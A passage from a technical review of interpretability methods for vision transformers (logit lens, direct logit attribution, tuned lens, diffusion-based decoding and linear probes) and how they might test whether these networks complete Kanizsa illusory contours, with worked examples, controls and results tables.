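$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. It is 1 when the correct class comes first. High values can mislead, since with 1,000 classes a score of 0.9 means that 100 wrong classes rank above the right one.

In the last layer, the correct class ranked first for 67 percent of patch tokens in ViT-B/16 and 61 percent in ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. The rate was highest, at 90 percent, in a model with only 100 classes to choose from. It was lowest, at 52 percent, in the model that averages its patch tokens, although its head learned from patches. That model is trained to predict the class from the average, so individual patches don't each have to identify it. Mean identifiability rose with depth in all seven models, for both class and patch tokens.

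To find the source of this information in ViT-B/32, Vilas and colleagues set the attention from each patch to every other patch to zero. The share of patches from which the class could be identified fell from 60.73 to 0.12 percent, which is roughly chance. Cutting the attention between the patches and the class token made no difference. Patches therefore get their class information largely from other patches.

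The map is hard to interpret at a gap because background patches also came to identify the object, though later than the patches that showed it. Even after Vilas and colleagues removed every patch that showed the object, 39 percent of the background patches still identified it, compared with 56 percent before. A water patch can identify a boat because boats usually float on water. Similarly, a blank patch between two inducers may identify the whole figure without representing an edge that runs through it.

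Vilas and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for each layer and token position, using ten examples per class, and compared them with the lens. The trained classifiers were more accurate in some inner layers, but their scores did not reliably predict which patches the model needed, as measured by removing patches and testing the model's accuracy. The lens did predict this, which is a reason to use it even though it reads early layers less well.

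### The layer at which a class first appears or settles

To get a single layer from a curve, a researcher can take the earliest layer at which the target ranks first or the layer from which it stays first. If the target ranks first after layer 5, third after layers 6 and 7, and first again from layer 8 on, the first rule gives layer 5 and the second gives layer 8. The difference matters because, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes for language models, later layers may overwrite a prediction that leads partway through the network.

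Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the first rule in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned copies of a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images with either blur or noise, at three strengths, and tested them on 1,000 new images. On blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9 percent in the original model to 75.3 percent in the copy trained on the strongest blur. On average, the correct class also reached first place at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models, and the change was larger for blur than for noise.

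Their average covers only images for which the correct class ranks first at some layer, so it can look early even in a model that often fails. Models may fail often on illusory figures, so a study of completion should also report the share of images for which the correct class never ranks first.

The first-appearance rule also works much better with 1,000 classes than with two, because the expected class rarely ranks first among 1,000 by chance. With a two-way score, such as figure against ground, pure noise gives the expected answer after layer 1 for half of all images. The rule would then indicate very early emergence where there is none, so a two-way score needs the stricter rule and a rotated control.

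*Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) uses the stricter rule and extends it to lower ranks. The class ranked $k$-th at the final layer has settled at the layer after which the class in position $k$ no longer changes. The paper tests this on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using a ViT-L/16 with 24 layers and reading predictions only from the class token. On average, the top class settled first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth.

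The ranks tend to settle in this order, but not always. Lioubashevski and colleagues measured agreement with a score that runs from −1 to 1 and counts ties as disagreement. It averaged 0.149, which means that about 57 percent of the pairs of positions settled in strict order. The effect was too large to be chance, but they also found a weaker version of it (0.082) in a language model with random weights. They think that transformers work through the ranks as separate tasks. To support this, they trained a classifier on the class token, and it identified the next rank to settle in 63.8 percent of cases, against 20 percent by chance. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The highest scores tend to be further apart, so later updates are less likely to change their order.

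The rank of a target affects when it settles. If "envelope" ends up first for a complete drawing and fourth for a fragmented one, it may settle later for the fragments only because fourth-ranked classes settle later than first-ranked ones, so the delay would not show that completion took extra layers. Comparing the difference between the scores of two fixed classes avoids this problem.

### Direct logit attribution

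The logit lens shows the prediction after a layer but not which component produced it. Direct logit attribution splits the final score among the components, which is possible because their outputs add up in the residual stream. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this method as an extension of the logit lens.

In ViT-B/16, the final class token is a sum of 157 terms, counting the initial embedding. Call these terms $\mathbf{u}_i$. The final normalization subtracts the mean $\bar z$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each dimension by a learned factor and adds a learned offset:

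$$\mathrm{LN}_f(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{g}\odot\frac{\mathbf{z}-\bar z}{\sigma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

To compare class A with class B, subtract the two rows of the classification head, $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}_A - \mathbf{w}_B$. Substituting the sum for $\mathbf{z}$ gives

$$s_A - s_B = \sum_{i} \frac{(\mathbf{w}\odot\mathbf{g})\cdot(\mathbf{u}_i-\bar u_i)}{\sigma} + \text{constant}.$$

Each term of the sum is the direct contribution of one component. The constant collects the offsets, which are the same for every image. The equation is exact as long as every term uses the $\sigma$ computed from the complete final vector.

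A small invented example shows why. The model's tokens have four entries, its learned factors are 1, and its offsets and initial embedding are zero. After normalization, the score for A over B is the first entry minus the second.

| Component | Output | First minus second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (3, −3, 0, 0) | +6 | +0.6 |
| Head 2 | (−4, 4, 0, 0) | −8 | −0.8 |
| Head 3 | (1, −1, 13, −13) | +2 | +0.2 |
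| MLP | (2, −2, 1, −1) | +4 | +0.4 |
| Sum | (2, −2, 14, −14) | +4 | +0.4 |

The mean of the summed vector is 0 and its standard deviation is 10, so each contribution is the third column divided by 10. The contributions add up to the model's real score of 0.4. Head 1, head 3 and the MLP favour A, while head 2 favours B.

If a researcher normalized each output separately, head 1 would get +2.83 and head 2 would get −2.83. They would appear equally strong, although head 2's output is a third larger. The four values would add up to about 2.75, which does not correspond to any actual score. Separate normalization removes the sizes of the outputs, which the method needs to compare.

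When $\sigma$ is held fixed, a head's contribution is a correct share of the score that the model produced, but it doesn't predict the score that the model would produce without the head. For example, head 3 contributes +0.2, so removing it should lower the score from 0.4 to 0.2. But most of its output lies in the last two entries, which affect the comparison only by increasing $\sigma$. Without head 3, the vector is (1, −1, 1, −1), its standard deviation is 1, and the score rises to 2.

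The method also misses the effects a component has through later ones. In the example, the MLP runs after the heads, so its push towards A might be a response to head 1, but the method credits it to the MLP. Early heads have the most layers after them, so their direct contributions are the least informative. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of language models, adds a learned correction because the plain method is biased for early heads. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores layer normalization altogether, which also drops the learned factors $\mathbf{g}$ and can change which heads appear strongest.

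For images, the most useful refinement is to split a head's contribution by source patch. This is possible because a head's output at the class token is a weighted sum of vectors from all the patches. With a fragmented outline, a researcher can check whether a head's contribution to the correct class's logit came from the patches with fragments or from the empty ones between them. The split is harder to interpret in late layers, because each patch token also contains information from elsewhere in the image.

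### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that early layers use the same format as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails in language models. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the lens leaves it out, which distorts the reading. The directions that represent a feature can also drift from layer to layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction of the lens differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia language models of very different sizes differed by 0.0068 bits.

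Their solution, the tuned lens, inserts a trained correction for each layer, called a translator:

$$\mathbf{s}_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathbf{W}\,\mathrm{LN}_f\!\left(\mathbf{A}_\ell\,\mathbf{z}_\ell + \mathbf{c}_\ell\right) + \mathbf{b}$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $\mathbf{A}_\ell$ converts the layer's format to that of the last layer. Training starts with a translator that leaves its input unchanged, then adjusts it to bring the lens output as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model stays frozen. In ViT-B/16, the translator would have about 590,000 trained parameters per layer.

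Because the translator is trained to match the model's predictions rather than the correct labels, its training doesn't push it to be more accurate than the model. But it can still produce the model's answer at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it. Suppose a network outputs "triangle" whenever three notches face one another, and computes this in layer 7. If something in layer 2 happens to correlate with that output, such as the number of white patches, the translator can learn to use it. The tuned lens would then output "triangle" at layer 2, five layers before the model has related the notches to one another.

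Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on features that the model also uses. They erased directions from the activations of Pythia 410M at layer 18 and measured how much the lens output and the model output changed. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence for that language model, but they did not test any vision models. Lioubashevski and colleagues also object that a lens designed to match the final prediction may hide how the lower-ranked answers change from layer to layer.

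It is doubtful that the tuned lens helps with images. *LatentLens* (2026) trained translators on about 1.15 million image tokens inside language models that accept images. They did better than the plain logit lens for one of four model pairs, by 1.8 percentage points, and worse for the other three. This result may not carry over to vision transformers, since the layers tested were in language models, but it gives no reason to prefer the tuned lens by default. For completion, the safest course is to train the translators only on photographs, test them on both aligned and rotated figures, and plot the plain lens results alongside. If only the tuned lens separates the aligned figures from the rotated ones at an early layer, the information is present there, but the model may not be using it.

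### When the model has no word for the shape

All these readings depend on the classes that the model can output. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include a triangle, so a vision transformer that predicts them could represent every side of a Kanizsa triangle and still produce a flat curve. If the curve for the drawn reference triangle is also flat, the missing class is the likely cause.

One way around this is to use fragmented outlines of objects that do have a class. Another is to use a model with a wider vocabulary. CLIP compares images with text, so a researcher can replace the rows of $\mathbf{W}$ with the vectors of captions such as "a white triangle". *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to image tokens in a model that combines vision with language. Tokens from a plate gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on, while tokens from a hat and a bowl gave the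 right noun in the earliest layers. A word like "round" is closer to the kind of prediction needed to test for completion. But these predictions again come from layers of the language model, which run after the vision transformer has finished, so they can't show where in the vision transformer the shape arose.

Words also describe a region only roughly, so a vocabulary of local appearance, such as BEiT's codes, is better for a missing region. BEiT's output layer was also trained directly on the tokens of hidden patches, which avoids the problem with reading patch tokens in ordinary classifiers, at least in the last layer. MAE's pixel values are less suitable because they can hide uncertainty. If black and white are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is grey, which looks the same as a confident prediction of grey. A distribution over codes can keep the two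 possibilities separate.

Arnold and Gröbner use this to set up a two-way score. They collect the codes that correspond to black pixels in the completed convex shape, and the codes that correspond to white background. With an average taken over each set, the direction is

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{k\in F}\mathbf{w}_k - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $F$ is the set of figure codes, $G$ the set of ground codes and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the output layer's vector for code $k$. Attribution then works as it does for two classes. It tells the researcher how far each head pushes a hidden patch towards black or white. Their curve for the whole residual stream stays near zero until the last layer and then turns towards the convex shape. But a mismatch between early layers and the output layer could also keep a curve flat, so this alone does not establish that the preference forms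 late.

Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that visual codes lack the stable meaning of words, and several codes may stand for much the same black patch. The patches that the contour crosses matter most for the contour, but they are part black and part white, so their codes may belong in neither set. BEiT's output layer learned to predict codes only for hidden patches, so this vocabulary suits masked completion but not a Kanizsa figure whose pixels are all visible.

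## Turning intermediate activations back into images

A picture reconstructed from a network's activations can show where a triangle's sides run and whether an edge stops halfway across a gap, which a class name or caption can't show. The researcher also doesn't have to choose in advance which property to look for. One way to make the picture is to pass the activations to an image generator. But the generator has learned what images usually look like, so it may draw an edge that the vision transformer never represented.

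### Diffusion Lens

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by vectors that describe the desired image. In a text-to-image system, these vectors are the output of a text encoder. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, replaced them with activations from the encoder's earlier layers. The procedure has three steps:

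1. Run the input through the encoder and save the activations $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ after layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the encoder's final normalization.
3. Pass the result to the diffusion model in place of the encoder's normal output, and generate an image:

$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(\mathbf{z}_\ell)\big)$$

This method is the logit lens with an image generator in place of the output layer, and it trains no new parameters. Without the normalization, the images were meaningless. The diffusion model learned only from final-layer outputs, so the method, like the logit lens, can miss information that earlier layers store in a different format.

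Toker and colleagues decoded every fourth layer of two text encoders and generated four images from each, using different random noise. In one of the systems, Deep Floyd, a single object usually appeared correctly between layers 4 and 16, but two objects with different colours needed layers 20 to 24. Parts often appeared before the relation between them. For "A cake on a cloud", the images from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, and the cake appeared on top of the cloud only at the final layer. Images decoded for a Kanizsa figure could likewise show notched discs at one layer and their correct arrangement several layers later.

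Ten annotators and the model GPT-4V judged the images by answering about 66,560 questions, such as whether a dog was present. The annotators were told to lean towards "yes", which makes things seem to emerge earlier. Their agreement on whether one of two objects was present was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Illusory edges are fainter than objects such as dogs, so a study of completion needs to measure them numerically.

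*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied Diffusion Lens to images. It used CLIP ViT-bigG/14, an image encoder with 48 layers and 16 heads per layer, because the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 already works from that encoder's output. In tests on eight ImageNet photographs, the images decoded from the residual stream began to resemble the input at around layer 30, whereas text encoders had given meaningful images from layer 0.

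Takatsuki and colleagues attribute this delay to the difference between vision and language. Part of it may have a simpler cause, which is the choice of vectors given to the generator. Toker and colleagues used the vectors of all the words, which already differ between prompts at layer 0. Kandinsky 2.2 takes a single vector per image, computed from the class token, and at layer 0 the class token is the same for every image. So layer 30 is where the class token becomes readable to this generator, and the patch tokens may hold the same information much earlier. Takatsuki and colleagues leave decoding the patch tokens to future work, although an illusory edge would most likely appear there first.

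### The Diffusion Steering Lens

Diffusion Lens works less well for single components. When Takatsuki and colleagues decoded the output of individual attention heads, many heads gave similar images that had little to do with the input. A single head's output probably differs too much from the complete vectors the generator was trained on.

Their alternative, the Diffusion Steering Lens, uses two runs of the encoder. The clean run processes the photograph, and the corrupted run processes an image of Gaussian noise. If a head's output is $\mathbf{x}$ in the clean run and $\mathbf{x}^*$ in the corrupted run, the lens replaces it with

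$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}^* + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}^*), \qquad \alpha = 100.$$

Every later head and MLP keeps its output from the corrupted run, so the image shows only the earlier head's direct contribution. The generator turns the resulting final vector into an image in 25 denoising steps.

In a made-up example, one coordinate of the head's output is 0.5 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run. Steering changes the corrupted value to 0.2 + 100 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 30.2. If all the other components add up to 4.0 in this coordinate in the corrupted run, the final vector has 34.2 there instead of the 4.2 it would have without steering, so the head now accounts for most of the value.

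Because of the final normalization, increasing $\alpha$ barely changes the result once the steered head dominates the vector. This fits Takatsuki and colleagues' observation that images were noisy at low $\alpha$ and stable above 10. The normalization also means that two heads whose outputs point in the same direction can give almost the same image, even if one output is twice as large. The image shows what a head contributes but not how much, so it needs a separate measure of size, such as direct logit attribution.

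Gaussian noise is a poor choice of corrupted image for studying completion, because the difference $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}^*$ then contains everything that distinguishes the figure from noise, including the discs. If the corrupted image were the rotated figure instead, the difference would contain only what depends on the discs' orientation.

### Testing the steering lens

Takatsuki and colleagues tested whether the images can be used to identify important heads. In one experiment, they ablated heads and measured how far CLIP's output moved. Ablating heads whose images resembled the input tended to move the output further, though this relation was weaker for Diffusion Lens. They show the relation in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient, and ablating some heads whose images closely resembled the input had little effect. They suggest that other components compensate when such a head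 is missing.

This test is somewhat circular, because the similarity of the images and the effect of ablation are both measured in CLIP's own output space. A head that moves the output towards the vector for a cup will tend to produce an image that scores as cup-like in CLIP, and removing the head will tend to move the output away from that vector. The test shows that the generator roughly preserves the direction of a head's contribution, but it doesn't check whether details such as the position of an edge are right.

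The other experiment added an overlay, such as a flower, to the photographs. A vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, judged whether the main subject of each head's image was a clearly visible flower. The researchers then ablated the heads that got a "yes", working back from the last layer. This moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the plain photograph, almost as well as ablating heads chosen by directly measuring the effect of each removal. Ablating random sets of the same size, drawn from the "no" heads in the same layers, worked less well. Overlays of a clock, a car, a fence and Santa Claus gave similar results.

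This is better evidence, because the images led to a prediction about what removing particular heads would do. The tests on eight photographs and one encoder show that the lens can find heads that contribute a large, familiar object, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails. None of them involved thin lines or blank gaps. Takatsuki and colleagues also warn that steering may change the content of a representation and that the generator can introduce artefacts.

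### The Kanizsa study

In *Towards Reverse-engineering the Kanizsa Illusion*, presented at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the same four researchers (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) report that the illusion occurs in vision transformers. They argue that this challenges the usual account of illusory contours as a product of predictive processing, because these networks are purely feedforward. To investigate the mechanism, they use a diffusion model to track how the network's predictions change across layers.

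The abstract doesn't specify the stimuli, the layers or any controls. The method it describes is consistent with the steering lens, but it doesn't use that name. It also doesn't specify whether the evidence for the illusion is decoded images or some other measurement. The abstract can therefore be cited as a report that a vision transformer shows the illusion, but it can't support a claim about the layer where completion emerges. If the evidence is a decoded image with an edge in the gap, either the transformer or the diffusion model could have produced that edge.

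### Whether the generator draws the missing edge

If the encoder's output represents only "four notched discs with the notches facing inwards", a diffusion model may still draw a light surface between the discs, because it has learned from many images in which such a surface covers part of a darker object. The resulting image would show a Kanizsa square with visible sides, even though no layer of the transformer had represented a side.

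Researchers who reconstruct images from brain scans have already run into this problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that translate brain activity into CLIP and other image features, then draw the image with a diffusion model. On a dataset whose test images differed from the training images, the results looked realistic but were often wrong, even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape. The team then shuffled the brain data, which removed all information about what the person had seen. They still got convincing images by generating five and keeping the best.

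They also ran a recovery check, which skips the brain data and feeds the generator the target image's true features. Images generated from CLIP features matched the target in meaning but differed clearly in appearance. Takatsuki and colleagues' lenses also rely on CLIP features. Kandinsky 2.2 is a different generator and may do better, but it should pass this check on sparse black-and-white figures before anyone interprets a faint line in its output. *BrainBits* (2024) reports that random outputs from such generators score far higher on standard measures than most people would expect.

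Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio. Let $T$ mean that the transformer represents the edge, and $C$ that a convincing edge appears in the image. The strength of the evidence is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if an edge appears in 90 percent of images when the transformer represents one and in 20 percent when it doesn't, the ratio of the two rates is 4.5. If a researcher generates five images and shows the best, the chance of getting at least one with an edge rises to $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 percent, when the transformer doesn't represent one, and to almost 100 percent when it does. The ratio then falls to about 1.5. Lowering the rate of false edges improves the ratio, but making the images sharper or more realistic doesn't. Researchers therefore need to measure the rate of false edges.

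Diffusion models can themselves be susceptible to illusions. *The Art of Deception* (Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) found human-like shifts in brightness and colour in the models' latent space, the compressed form in which many of them build an image. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) examined six such models and found that all had layers that responded differently to two physically identical regions that look different to people. In the main model, switching off 140 sensitive channels in one layer reduced this difference in the next layer by 43.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for random channels.

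But when Ranka and Chopra copied these activations into the model as it generated a matched image without the illusion, the pixels didn't measurably change. A diffusion model can therefore represent an illusion without drawing it, which weakens the objection a little. The illusions in these two studies involved brightness, colour and size, so we still don't know how often a diffusion model adds an illusory contour.

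### Controls that could separate the two explanations

The simplest control is to decode the rotated figure with the same starting noise as the aligned one. If a square appears in both images, the generator probably supplied it. If a square appears only for the aligned figure, the encoder's output must differ between the two figures, but it might differ only in the direction of the notches. Rotation alone can't rule out that the generator, like people, completes a square only when the notches face one another.

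*Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* is a stronger example to follow. Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) showed seven people abutting gratings and reconstructed images from their brain activity. They measured the dominant line orientation in each image instead of judging it by eye. When the illusory line was at right angles to the grating, the dominant orientation was closer to the illusory line than to the grating in 61.1 percent of trials. As a control, they gave the generator features that a convolutional network had computed from the same gratings, with noise added to match the features decoded from the brain. The proportion was then close to zero, so the generator was not adding the line.

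This control worked because the convolutional network showed no sign of representing the illusory line. With a vision transformer, the features come from the network under test and may already contain the completed edge. One substitute would be to run the encoder on each disc alone, in its usual position and orientation, and average the four outputs. The encoder could not have related the discs, because it would never see two together. If the generator still drew a square from the average, it would have added the square itself. A blank result would be weaker evidence that the generator adds nothing, because the average might be unlike anything it learned from. Repeating the procedure with four separate drawn objects would test whether the generator can handle such averages.

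Images can also be reconstructed without a trained generator. In *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) adjusted the pixels of an image until it produced the same internal activations as the illusory figure, while constraining the pixels around the inducers. Illusory shapes appeared for early layers of several convolutional networks, but not for untrained networks or control images. This makes a learned image prior an unlikely explanation. Their conference abstract reports no results for vision transformers.

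Optimization can still influence the result. *Illusions as Features* describes a related method that generates images by sending error signals backwards through a trained classifier, and reports images that match human perception of classical illusions. The backward pass adds a form of feedback that the network doesn't have when it classifies an image, so the illusion may arise during that pass.

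The table lists the main controls and, for each, the closest test on another system. No known study reports any of these controls for Kanizsa figures decoded from a vision transformer with a diffusion model.

| Control | What it would detect | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated discs, same starting noise | A generator that draws a shape between any notched discs | Kobayashi and Nishida, control images with convolutional networks |
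| All notches facing outwards | A generator that responds to symmetry | None known |
| Many random seeds, with every image counted | Selection of lucky images | Toker and colleagues, four seeds per layer with text encoders |
| Recovery check with a drawn square and with separate discs | A generator that can't draw the edge, or always adds it | Shirakawa and colleagues, other target images |
| Matched features without completion | A generator that completes whatever it receives | Cheng and colleagues, with brain activity |
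| Average of single-disc outputs | The same, when the transformer is under test | None known |
| Several types of generator | A quirk of one generator | Cheng and colleagues, three generators |
| Rotated figure as the corrupted image | Steered images that show only the discs | None known |

The order in which the discs and the edge appear across layers is another check on whether the generator added the edge. The generator is the same at every layer, but it can draw the discs only once the class token represents them in a usable format. If the discs and the edge first appear together at layer 30, the generator may have added the edge as soon as it could draw the discs. If the discs are already clear at layer 30 and the edge appears only at layer 36, something in the encoder's output changed in between. That change could be a more precise representation of the notches, so the experiment should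 also decode the rotated figure at the same layers and measure the strength of any edge in the gap at each one.

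## Testing whether each patch is encoded as figure or ground

A linear probe is a very small classifier trained to predict one property, chosen in advance, from a single layer's activations, such as whether a patch belongs to the object or the background. It doesn't need an image generator, which might add the property itself. Figure-ground organization is a natural property to test first because a viewer who sees Kanizsa's white triangle also sees it as the figure. A network that completes the triangle might therefore encode the blank patches inside it differently from those outside.

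### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method as a general tool. They compare probes to thermometers at many places in a network, because probes take readings without changing the model. For figure and ground, the procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes from here on.
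2. Run photographs with known object outlines through it, and save every patch token $\mathbf{f}$ after every layer.
3. Label each patch 1 if it shows the object and 0 if it shows the background.
4. For each layer, find the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the labels.
5. Measure the accuracy on photographs that the probe has not seen.

The probe's estimate that a patch is figure is

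$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}+b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose tokens have two entries and training gives $\mathbf{w}=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$. For the token $(1, 0.5)$, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives $p=\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the probe labels the patch as figure. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ for a figure patch and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a ground patch. The loss here is 0.31 if the patch is figure and 1.31 if it is ground. In ViT-B/16, a probe has 768 weights and one constant, and it applies the same values to all 196 patches. Every local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum, so differences between layers mostly come from the activations.

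A probe measures how accessible information is in a layer. As Alain and Bengio point out, later layers can't add information about an image that the pixels lack, but they can make the existing information easier to read. In the convolutional network ResNet-50, a probe's error in predicting the object's class fell from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent at the end of the network. A single patch token can also gain information from other patches through attention.

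### What a high score can hide

A high probe score doesn't by itself show that training taught the model anything about figure and ground. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the error from 8 to 2 percent. Probes therefore need a network with random weights as a baseline, just as the closure index does.

A probe could also do well by labelling central patches as figure, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle and every patch token contains a position embedding. The **spatial prior** is the share of training photographs that show the object at a given position, and it measures how well this strategy works. *Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for claims about visual representations, adds a related check that reads the same patch positions after removing the image content.

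The researcher can also scramble the labels, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did with sequence models by giving each input the labels of another. On one task, probes trained on the swapped labels scored between 24.15 and 24.32 percent, almost exactly the 24.23 percent that position alone allows, while probes trained on the correct labels reached 100 percent. With photographs, the researcher can pair each one with the outline from another, which leaves the probe little to learn except the spatial prior.

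*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe on a language model can memorize. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can solve it only by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model.

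Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The first layer of their language model gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). For a vision transformer, the control task could assign each grid position a fixed random label. Even a linear probe might do well on this task, because it can separate 196 linearly independent vectors in 768 dimensions in any way.

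Correlated properties are harder to control for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects the word's identity. A figure-ground probe might similarly learn to associate fur and feathers with figure and sky with ground.

Finally, the model may not use what the probe finds. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model's last activation holds a value $Z$ that is either 0 or 1, and its two output scores are 0 and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always chooses the first answer, even though a probe could recover $Z$ without error. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the activations, as *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) does for pairs of patches and Arnold and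 Gröbner do for convexity. A low probe score shows only that a linear probe can't find the property at that point, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

### A study of 25 encoders

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) is the broadest application of this method to figure and ground so far. It covers 25 pretrained models from four families: supervised classifiers, models trained on images with text (such as CLIP), masked models (such as MAE and BEiT) and three generations of DINO. Thirteen are Base models with 12 layers, and the other twelve are Large models with 24.

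The photographs come from MSRA-10K, a collection where each image has one dominant object and an outline of it. The researchers used 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They excluded patches that contain both object and background, because these have no clear label. They trained each probe for 2,000 steps and kept the step and the layer with the lowest validation loss. The 3,108 probes, which work out to seven for each of the 444 layers, took 120 hours on a graphics processor.

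On the test photographs, probes on all 25 pretrained models beat the spatial prior by a wide margin. Probes on the random-weight versions did much worse, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the result. But results on these photographs can't show whether a model has learned something general about shape or has learned which textures tend to belong to objects.

### Replacing the textures

To test whether the probes detected figure and ground or only textures such as fur and sky, the researchers applied probes trained on photographs to altered images without retraining them. They kept the object's outline in each test photograph but filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. If a probe relied on the original textures, its accuracy should fall to chance.

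Two further versions guard against shortcuts. One swaps the two fills, so preferring a particular texture gives a probe no overall advantage across the two images. The other splits the object with a straight line and fills the halves differently. This was necessary because separating the regions by texture, then picking one by its size or closeness to the centre, worked well on the simpler images. When the object has two textures, that strategy finds only half of it. Each of the three versions was made with textures and with colours, giving six variants of every photograph.

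Most probes transferred well, and several performed as well as they had on the original photographs. The probe on BEiT-3-L, a large masked model that also learned from text, lost almost nothing. Probes on most supervised classifiers did substantially worse, mainly on the plain colours, but still beat the spatial prior. DeiT III did much better than the other supervised classifiers.

This is good evidence that the probes rely on shape, but it doesn't yet show which aspect of shape, because the outlines come from photographs. The object is still usually near the centre, and a horse filled with a brick texture still has a horse's outline.

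### Isolating single shape cues

The next set of images removes familiar objects altogether. Each type presents one cue from research on human vision, again with random textures and colours and with swapped fills:

- **Surroundedness:** a random, irregular shape lies entirely within the background. It covers either 8 to 25 percent of the image, avoiding the centre, or 50 to 60 percent.
- **Convexity:** a curved arc divides the image in two, and the region that bulges outwards counts as figure. It can be the smaller or the larger region.
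- **Symmetry:** three wavy edges divide the image into four columns. Two neighbouring edges are mirror images of each other, and the region they enclose counts as figure.
- **Parallelism:** a winding stripe of constant width, one third of the image wide, counts as figure.

The researchers chose the sizes so that simple rules based on the centre would do badly. They also computed the accuracy of three such rules, which chose from the true regions by area, by overlap with the centre or by distance from the centre.

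Surroundedness had the strongest effect. Every model beat the baselines, including distance from the centre, which reached 59.8 percent. Many predictions were nearly perfect. An earlier version of the study lists 98.5 percent for the large masked model EVA-02-L and 84.2 percent for FlexiViT-B, the weakest model.

The table shows accuracies for the other three cues in six of the models. "Photo" means a probe trained on photographs, and "direct" means one trained on other images of the same cue. AugReg-B is a supervised ViT-B/16. The paper plots the random-weight results without listing their values.

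| Model | Convexity, photo | Convexity, direct | Symmetry, photo | Symmetry, direct | Parallelism, photo | Parallelism, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 73.0% | 97.7% | 50.1% | 80.2% | 63.5% | 91.8% |
| CLIP-L | 68.5% | 93.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% | 84.4% |
| DINOv2-L | 67.7% | 94.4% | 55.2% | 81.8% | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| MAE-L | 62.2% | 93.9% | 50.2% | 79.4% | 52.5% | 86.6% |
| AugReg-B | 60.8% | 89.3% | 50.5% | 60.7% | 53.0% | 84.3% |
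| FlexiViT-B | 55.5% | 90.2% | 50.4% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| Spatial prior | 53.1% | 58.2% | 50.1% | 47.6% | 49.6% | 56.1% |
| Best simple rule | 55.0% | – | 52.3% | – | 62.7% | – |

For convexity, all 25 models scored above the best simple rule, though FlexiViT-B did so by only half a point. The median score was 63.2 percent. This is a real but modest preference for the convex side, and its size depends on the details of the test. BEiT-3-L, for example, scored 87.8 percent in the earlier version of the study and 73.0 percent in the revision.

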